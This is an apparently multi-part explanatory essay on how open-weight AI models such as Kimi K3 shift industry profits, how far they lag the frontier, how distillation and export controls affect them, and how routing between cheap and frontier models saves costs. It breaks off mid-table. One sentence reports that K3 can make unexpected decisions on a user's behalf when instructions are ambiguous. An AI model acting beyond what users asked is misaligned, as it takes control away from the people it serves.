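When Coinbase's software sends a request to a Chinese model instead of Claude, Anthropic loses a sale. But whoever runs the Chinese model still needs chips. This is why Taboga expects open-weight models to redistribute the AI industry's profits among chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and application makers. The profits go to the owners of what he calls complementary assets, the other things a customer needs to make a model useful.

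### Where the money goes

Take a customer who pays Anthropic $100 a month. According to PitchBook, Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026. About $56 therefore goes to suppliers of chips and data centres, and Anthropic has $44 for everything else. The customer then moves the work to an open-weight model that a cloud company hosts for $20, of which $15 pays for compute. (The $20 and $15 are invented.)

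| Who ends up with the $100 | Claude | Open model, same work | Open model, five times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute suppliers | $56 | $15 | $75 |
| Anthropic | $44 | $0 | $0 |
| Hosting company | $0 | $5 | $25 |
| Customer (money saved) | $0 | $80 | $0 |

If the customer runs the same amount of work as before, most of the money leaves the AI industry. Compute suppliers lose $41 and the hosting company gains $5. The suppliers recover their old income only if the customer runs about 3.7 times as much work. So the industry keeps its profits only if cheaper AI leads people to use a lot more of it.

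Taboga thinks cheap models increased demand for chips after DeepSeek released R1, its cheap reasoning model, in January 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. Closed models were also growing quickly, so cheap models may not have caused much of that rise. Still, companies kept buying chips after a very cheap model came close to the frontier.

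Some of the customers in the table sell AI themselves. Lindy, one of them, cut its model bill by about 90%, and it can keep the savings as profit unless competition from other email assistants forces it to lower its prices.

In the table, the open model's developer receives no revenue. Under a permissive licence like R1's, a cloud company can download the weights and sell access to the model without paying the developer.

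### What a customer buys besides the model

An insurer that wants help with claims needs more than a model's weights. The weights contain no information about events after training ended, so the insurer needs a search system that finds the right policy and claim and adds them to the request. It also needs tools that let the model query its databases, and software (a "harness") that calls the model repeatedly, reads its output and handles failures. Running all of this fast enough to give quick answers takes enough chips. The insurer also wants a supplier that promises in a contract to keep the service running and the data safe. Taboga points out that publishing a model's weights provides none of this.

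Moonshot ran short of chips within days of releasing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July 2026 because two days of demand had brought it close to its capacity limit. Existing subscribers kept their access. K3 was also slow, producing 33 tokens a second, compared with 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 for Claude Fable 5. Chinese developers are short of computing power partly because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

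Taboga takes the pause to show that a frontier-class model is not a complete product without the capacity to serve it. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* also cited the pause as evidence against the idea that open models reduce the need for compute. But Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so no other company could host the model. Once the weights were out, which Moonshot planned for 27 July at the latest, any cloud company with spare chips could sell K3 to the people Moonshot had turned away. The money would then go to the company with the chips, as Taboga's argument predicts.

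Complementary assets give frontier developers less protection than it first appears, because cloud companies also offer computing capacity, search, security and contracts, and can combine these with an open model. Anthropic is best protected where it has built the complementary assets itself, as with Claude Code.

Companies that run open models on their own machines must do much of this work themselves. Deepak Dhanak, co-founder of the coding startup Rocket, told Financial Express that a buyer's own staff must operate, calibrate and evaluate the model, and that this can offset the savings. If a cloud company hosts the model, the buyer no longer has to operate it but still has to calibrate and evaluate it.

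Customers with a working system have usually fitted it to one developer's models. They have built coding agents into their systems and written prompts and tests around how a particular model behaves. Their chat histories and personal settings also do not transfer easily.

Taboga sees the effect of these switching costs in a study of the OpenRouter marketplace. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of its tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, although open models cost 23 cents and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. He concludes that customers were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid the trouble of switching. They may also have been paying for the last 10% of performance. But less than a year later, most of OpenRouter's traffic was going to models other than the leading American developers' closed ones.

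OpenRouter's users can change models with little effort, so their choices are a poor guide to what banks and hospitals will do. Banks and hospitals need records of how a supplier handles data, and a company they can hold liable. Chinese law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence. An American company can avoid sending data to China by running a Chinese model on its own servers, but it still has to deal with the model's faults. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

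### Two releases, two sell-offs

Taboga looks for signs of redistribution in the stock market by comparing the days around the releases of R1 and K3. Broad share indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the heaviest losses.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
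| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

DeepSeek charged less than 4% as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model, o1-preview. Published accounts put the compute cost of training R1 and its base model at about $5.9 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while the Stanford AI Index estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The figures for DeepSeek came mostly from the company itself, and analysts later doubted them. But if they were even roughly right, AI companies would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, which would hurt Nvidia most.

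K3 offered no comparable saving. Moonshot priced it at about the level of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. Taboga therefore reads K3 as news that one more company could sell near-frontier AI at the going price. This would hurt companies, such as Zhipu, that sold the same thing and had little else to offer. Huxiu's *智谱AI两个交易日跌超3000亿港元，Kimi K3发布打破估值逻辑* (2026) explains that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was aimed at the same large programming projects as K3, which had just beaten it in a coding ranking.

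Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but their shares hardly moved. Taboga credits their other businesses, which give them customers, infrastructure and ways to earn money from a model. But their shares could have fallen this little even if those businesses did not protect the value of their models. If models made up 3% of Alibaba's value and lost 35% of their worth, as Zhipu did, Alibaba's shares would fall only about 1%. Both companies had also invested in Moonshot, but its valuation of around $30 billion was small compared with theirs.

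### What the share prices cannot settle

Taboga warns that other news affected both periods, and he does not claim to measure the effect of either release. The daily figures for K3 show how serious this problem is.

Moonshot released the model in the early hours of 17 July in Beijing, according to Sing Tao Headline's *月之暗面据报最快半年内登陆港股 「Kimi时刻」掀美科技股急跌* (2026). It was still 16 July in New York, where the chip index fell 4.3% that day. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Get Hit as AI Spending Anxiety Builds* attributed the drop to doubts about AI spending and to American strikes on Iran. The index fell another 1.6% on 17 July, the first full American trading day after the release, according to CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*. So about three-quarters of the fall in Taboga's table came before American investors had a full trading day to react.

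Chip shares were vulnerable anyway. The index had risen 105% between March and late June, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Stocks Sink Into Bear Market As 105% AI Rally Fizzles*, and several investors CNA interviewed blamed the fall on profit-taking and borrowed money.

Part of Zhipu's fall also came before K3's release. Its shares lost 28.5% on 17 July, so to reach Taboga's total of 35.1% they must already have fallen about 9% on 16 July, when the Hong Kong market closed hours before K3 came out. They lost another 19.6% on 20 July, after the period Taboga measured.

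A fall of 28.5% in one day is still hard to explain without K3, but Zhipu's share price overreacts to any news. *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (Stephan, 2026) reports that only about 13.5% of the shares trade freely and that they had jumped 33% in one day in June. A ban on selling by some early investors had also ended on 8 July, which raised the number of tradable shares to 3.2 times its previous level, according to Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026). Zhipu's price rose that day, so the end of the ban cannot alone have caused the crash.

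Huxiu suggests another reason, which is that investors had paid extra for Zhipu's shares because very few AI developers were publicly traded, and Moonshot was now preparing to list as well. Zhipu's share price could therefore fall even if the company lost no customers.

The American results seem to be only weak evidence against Taboga's thesis. Alphabet, which has cloud computing, advertising and its own chips, fell 6.5%, while futures linked to Anthropic fell only 1.8%. But Alphabet lost 4.4% on 16 July alone, when news emerged that Google was months late with its most powerful model. The Anthropic futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be a poor guide to what most investors thought.

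Some investors saw K3 as evidence for a slowdown. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée said the market feared that American companies would use Chinese models more and Anthropic's less, which would reduce investment in Anthropic and eventually demand for chips. Mint's *China’s moonshot AI adds to chip investors’ worries* also linked the sell-off to this risk. Fear of a slowdown would lower the share prices of both Zhipu and Nvidia, but they would also fall if Zhipu faced a new competitor while Nvidia had unrelated bad news. Sales figures can distinguish between these explanations better than three days of share prices can.

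### The precedent of open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, usually for free. When it spread in the 1990s, established software companies feared it would destroy their profits. Three decades later, free and paid software both support profitable businesses, and Taboga expects something similar in AI.

Free software appealed most to organisations with engineers who could adapt and maintain it. Many others kept paying for finished products that came with support. Free web-server software also helped make the commercial internet possible, which brought new customers to companies selling databases and cloud computing. Some companies that had opposed free software later profited from it directly. Microsoft, once openly hostile to free software, now supports the Linux operating system on its cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free alternative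 to its own database.

AI companies have started doing the same. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all released open-weight models. Nvidia has the most obvious motive, because people who run free models need chips.

Taboga also draws on this history to argue that free competitors keep innovation going. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a leading index of model capability. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, K3 affected when Anthropic released Opus 5 but did not speed up research.

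Taboga acknowledges two weaknesses in the comparison. Software companies whose main product became free could lose heavily even while the industry prospered. Open-weight models also come from companies that spend large sums training them and release them for strategic reasons, whereas much open-source software began with volunteers.

Zhipu shows how expensive this can be. In 2025 it had a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million, according to UDN's *智譜上市半年迎首批限售股解禁 擬募314億港元加碼AI布局* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had used 93% of the money from its January stock market listing, and in July it raised another HK$31.4 billion, largely for research, computing power and expansion. Moonshot has raised more than 37 billion yuan since it began three years ago, and DeepSeek recently raised $7.4 billion.

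These companies depend on investors at least as much as Anthropic does, and they find it harder to earn the money back because others can host the models they publish. Volunteers can keep improving free software after a sponsor leaves, but few could pay for a frontier-scale training run. If the money ran out, the published weights would remain available but fall further behind each year. Developers can also keep their next model closed. In July, The Decoder described the forthcoming Qwen 3.8 as Alibaba's first open-weight release "in a while".

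A shortage of new open-weight models would hurt the companies that host them, but frontier developers would keep their customers for longer.

### Who would pay for the frontier

The AI industry can grow while its independent frontier developers shrink. If total spending on AI rose from $100 billion to $180 billion and the independents' share fell from 60% to 30%, their revenue would fall from $60 billion to $54 billion, while everyone else's would rise from $40 billion to $126 billion.

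Whether the frontier keeps advancing then depends on what the companies that gain from this shift do with the money. Taboga's evidence concerns profits and use, and a healthy industry could still spend less on building the best model. A company that hosts open models wants them to be cheap and good enough to attract customers. Nvidia wants people to run as many models as possible, whether or not they are the best.

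Google has stronger reasons to stay at the frontier. It sells its own models and can fund research with advertising and cloud revenue when model sales are weak. The four biggest American AI operators expected to spend a total of more than $725 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg. That is about seven times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

But some of that spending depends on the independents, because the larger companies build data centres partly to rent to them. PitchBook describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. If a customer on Amazon's cloud replaces Claude with an open model hosted there, Amazon keeps the customer, but its stake in Anthropic may lose value.

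Having other income does not guarantee a good model either. In July, Google's flagship model was running months late even though the company had plenty of money. Anthropic and OpenAI could release better models in the meantime. If both had to cut back their research, a delay like Google's could slow progress across the whole frontier.

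## How quickly cheaper models catch up

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier by one measure and eight to ten months behind by another. The difference could determine whether a frontier model earns back its cost before a cheaper one matches it. The lag could also change, because the developers of cheaper models learn a lot from frontier models, and in the autumn of 2026 American AI companies and the US government were both making that harder.

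### Measuring the lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been around three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the lag for that year at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, also differ by 8 points (150 and 158). The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the October estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI used a different method to calculate it.

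For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the lag from four months to six. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, of nearly seven months.

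The result also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. K2.6 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to outscore it. Epoch AI counts from the release of the first model that outscores the open-weight one. Its average therefore understates how long a new frontier model is on sale before an open-weight model matches it, which is the period that matters for earning back its cost.

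### Why other tests show longer lags

Open-weight models are further behind on most tests of particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers both short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks.

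| What the tests cover | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–5 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 |
| Public benchmarks | mid-2026 | 4–6 |
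| Private benchmarks | mid-2026 | 8–10 |

The last two rows come from 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Any developer can tune a model to public benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. A company's own work resembles a private benchmark because no developer has seen it beforehand.

However, private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, which may configure them badly and lower their scores. OpenAI has also had access to some questions in one private benchmark, which could have raised its scores.

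These comparisons all leave out frontier models that nobody outside the company can use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February. If an open-weight model matched Fable four months after Fable's release, it would be nearly eight months behind what Anthropic's own researchers had been using. Anthropic's lead in research depends on that longer gap, but its sales depend on the four months after release, because it earns nothing from a model before selling it.

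The lag also depends on how much the buyer wants to save. Kimi K3 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a leading index when it came out, but Taboga calculates that it cost only 35% less to run through the tests. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 after four months at about 40% of the cost per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5 after five months, at 28 cents a task instead of $12.50. Buyers who want to run a model on a consumer graphics card may have to wait up to a year, according to a 2025 finding listed by Epoch AI.

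### New methods reopen the gap

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the gap widens and narrows in a cycle that a single average doesn't show. A frontier developer discovers a new way to improve models and jumps ahead. Others work out what it did and copy it, which closes the gap until the next discovery.

One analysis divides the history of language models into three periods and uses different benchmarks for each. In the first, developers improved models mostly by making them bigger. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. Open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. The second period began seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek took eight and a half months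 to match it. The third period, the agent period, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three intervals are limited evidence for that trend, and the last one depends on the choice of Opus 4.5 as the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by 30% instead of half. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown.

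Frontier developers are also releasing models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. When K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7. A developer can therefore catch up with a particular model in less time without getting closer to the current frontier.

Buyers may not choose a model on benchmarks alone. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own combined score, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

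### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Lambert admits that open models have stayed closer to the frontier than he and many other experts expected, given how much more leading American developers can spend. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. The gap is similar for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the capabilities index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

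In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho looks at three ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute: inventing better methods, copying those of frontier developers, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Each helps a poorer developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than it helps richer rivals. If everyone learns to train the same model with half the compute, the richest developer still has ten times as much compute as the others.

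Richer developers probably have an advantage in inventing new techniques, because testing ideas takes compute, and most of developers' spending on compute goes on experiments. Frontier developers can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho credits OpenAI and Google with the most notable advances, including reasoning models. However, a shortage of chips may push a company like DeepSeek to try risky ideas that save compute, and some of them have worked.

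Copying is easier than inventing because a rival's success shows that a method works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a company that copies a method still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and frontier developers keep improving theirs in the meantime. Frontier developers can copy too, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing their work. Copying also hasn't removed the need for research, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

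Distillation more clearly helps the poorer developer, who sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In early 2025, DeepSeek used its own R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models this way. The results below are from two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token.

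| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model nearly matches R1 on MATH but trails it by 24 percentage points on AIME, which is harder. Someone who saw only the MATH results would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability the student model acquired.

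This kind of training needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Ho. OpenAI charges $50 per million tokens for text written by GPT-6 Astra, and at that price 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $5 million at the same price. Both sums are tiny compared with what frontier developers spend on research and training.

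Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but not tenfold. His evidence is patchy. The open-weight Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini does much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

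Ho's estimate fits the measured lags quite well. If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of three to five, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute is effectively behind by a factor of only 2 to 3.3. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, so that gap corresponds to a lag of five to nine months, compared with about 17 months without distillation. This assumes that new methods spread quickly to everyone and that training compute keeps growing at the same rate, but it suggests that distillation could account for much of the difference between a lag of six months and one of well over a year.

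### Why imitation is weaker on long tasks

A model trained by imitation learns mostly from examples of its teacher doing things right. When it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that none of those examples covered, where it is more likely to make another. This matters little when the task is to answer one question, but an agent that has to take many steps in a row is much more likely to go wrong somewhere.

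If the model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and the task has T steps, then

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one over 100 steps. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so it doesn't account for one mistake making the next more likely. The share of tasks that fail may be lower than 63%, because a model that notices a mistake may be able to undo it.

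In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds, so its training includes its own mistakes and ways to recover from them. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on this kind of training. Ho likewise expects poorer developers to need their own practice tasks and the compute to run them. Frontier models can still help, for example by writing practice tasks or grading attempts, but developers trying to catch up have to pay to run the attempts.

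AISI's results are consistent with this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven on the simulated attacks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. But AISI had only a few simulations and could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It is also unclear how much Z.ai relied on distillation to train GLM-5.2.

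Lambert expects open models to remain six to nine months behind overall. The lag is likely to be longest for the long agentic tasks that frontier developers hope will earn them the most.

### What could cut off the supply

Frontier developers have started to block distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because these defences had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same article reports that the defences also slowed Moonshot, which responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models. A defence by two companies therefore loses much of its effect if a third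 sells a model that is nearly as good. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's design.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Chinese developers had been avoiding limits on importing advanced American chips by renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre has already installed. Some operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the government will decide case by case.

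The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for training a large model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a large training run, 750 of them would take more than seven months. Kimi K3 is much larger than K2.5. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent smaller numbers of chips in unconnected data centres. That would help more with serving customers than with training, which needs chips that work closely together.

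Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its compute abroad. It has released a major model roughly every six months, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. In that case, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is four months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. With six months between flagships, the lag grows to ten months before the next one arrives, and averages seven. With a year between them, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. If only Moonshot slowed down, buyers would notice much less, because other developers' releases would fill some of the gap.

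Z.ai and DeepSeek may be less affected. They have been working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the limits on compute to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Z.ai's releases only partly match these expectations. GLM-5.5 was late, but the company still updated an existing model and released it as GLM-5.4.

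Congress may try to restrict who uses Chinese models. On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from abilities extracted from American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also found that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

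Such bans would not remove existing models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share them. Some companies may still avoid Chinese ones. The coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairmen also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. This could increase the supply of cheap models, because American open-weight developers could distil frontier models with permission, while Chinese developers would have to get around defences against distillation.

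Developers could also stop publishing weights by choice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Other companies have moved toward publishing weights, as Baidu did after the success of DeepSeek R1.

The chip shortage may encourage Chinese developers to keep publishing their models so that foreign companies can host them, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out. American export controls may therefore slow the training of new Chinese models while giving developers another reason to release them openly.

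If developers stopped publishing weights, buyers could no longer run new models themselves or choose among hosting companies, but they might still have cheap models. Muse Spark, a closed model, costs far less than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in April it scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points more than the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Buyers can therefore get a cheaper alternative sooner than the lag of open-weight models suggests.

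### If the frontier slows

If frontier developers had to cut back, cheaper models would also improve more slowly, but the gap in ability would narrow first. At the frontier's recent pace, cheaper models that stay six months behind trail by 7 points on the capabilities index. If that pace halved, they would soon trail by only 3.5 points. Frontier developers would then have a smaller advantage to charge for while they were short of money.

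A frontier developer could stop competitors from distilling its best model by keeping it for its own researchers, which would protect its lead, but it would then have no new model to sell. Giving access only to selected customers is a compromise, though it also limits sales.

Copying and distillation can bring trailing developers close to the frontier, but Ho argues that only invention can take them past it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag roughly twice as far behind if they did not learn from American models, which suggests that they can still make progress independently. If frontier developers stopped advancing, the companies behind them could run out of things to copy and would then have to pay for the experiments that their richer competitors used to run.

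## Which work still needs a frontier model

A cheaper model that is six months behind the frontier can do any work that frontier models did well enough six months ago. To save money, a business has to separate that work from the rest, but both kinds often arrive in the same stream of requests. For example, an email assistant may have to confirm a meeting and then answer a complaint from a customer's lawyer.

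### Routing before or after the cheap model tries

Routing software can choose a model as soon as a request arrives. A small classifier reads the request, predicts how well each model would handle it, and picks the cheapest one likely to handle it well enough. HybridLLM, an early system described in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), predicts how much worse the small model's answer would be than the large model's, and uses the small model if the predicted gap is below a set limit.

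The alternative is a cascade, in which the cheap model answers every request and software checks each answer. The software might prompt the model to rate its confidence, or run the same request several times and compare the answers. If an answer fails the check, the software sends the request to the frontier model.

Let c_s be the cost of the cheap model's attempt, c_f the cost of the frontier model's, and a the share of cheap answers that the software accepts. Then

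expected cost per request = c_s + (1 − a) × c_f

If the cheap model costs $0.10 per request, the frontier model costs $1.00 and the software accepts 70% of the cheap model's answers, the average request costs $0.40, which is 60% less than using the frontier model for everything. A classifier that picked the same 70% in advance would lower the average to $0.37, because hard requests would skip the cheap model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that every request in a cascade includes the cost of the cheap model, or several times that cost if the check needs several answers. With five cheap answers per request, the average in this example rises to $0.80.

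Some wrong answers will pass the check. Suppose each one costs the business $10 and the frontier model would have got all of them right.

| Accepted answers that are wrong | Cost per request, including mistakes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | 60% |
| 1% | $0.47 | 53% |
| 5% | $0.75 | 25% |
| 10% | $1.10 | None (10% more expensive) |

A stricter check catches more mistakes but sends more requests to the frontier model. If it accepts only 40% of the cheaper model's answers, the cost is $0.70, not counting the cost of any mistakes it misses.

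### Telling easy requests from hard ones

Software can't tell from a cheap model's overall accuracy which requests the model will get right. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the frontier model is right 99% of the time and costs 25 times as much, and the business wants 98% of answers to be right. If the software can't tell easy requests from hard ones, it has to send 89% of them to the frontier model, and the business saves only about 11%.

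*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router, which always picked the right model for each request, would cut costs by 85% on average without lowering quality. Some real systems come fairly close. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, lists MixLLM, which achieved 97% of GPT-4's quality at 24% of its cost, and BEST-Route, which cut costs by 60% and lost 1.6% of quality. But quality can fall faster as the savings grow. When HybridLLM sent 20% of requests to the smaller of two models, quality fell by at most 1%. At 40%, it fell by about 4%, and by up to 10% when the two models were further apart in ability.

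These results depend partly on the particular tests used and on models that are now old. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a large comparison in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple ones.

Cascades also depend on the cheap model's estimates of its own accuracy. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading in education. With two Claude models, the cascade cost 76% less than using the large model for everything. With two Gemini models, it graded less accurately than the large model alone, because the small model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared models' estimates of their accuracy with their actual accuracy in 304 combinations of model and test conditions, and found that the models were overconfident in 66% of them.

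A good average, like a good benchmark score, can hide a serious weakness. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but gets every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong. A hospital would be safer sending all such questions to a model that can answer them, however high the cheap model's confidence.

Hard requests also tend to be longer, so routing easy requests to a cheaper model saves less and frontier developers keep more of their revenue. Suppose 2% of requests need the frontier model, which charges 25 times as much per token. If all requests are equally long, routing cuts the bill by 94%. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if each hard request uses 100 times as many tokens as an easy one, routing cuts the bill by only about 32%. The frontier developer then loses 98% of the requests but keeps about two-thirds of its revenue.

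### What a finished task costs

Kimi K3 used so many tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a suite of tests, that it lost much of its price advantage. Taboga lists what the suite cost to run on six models in July 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
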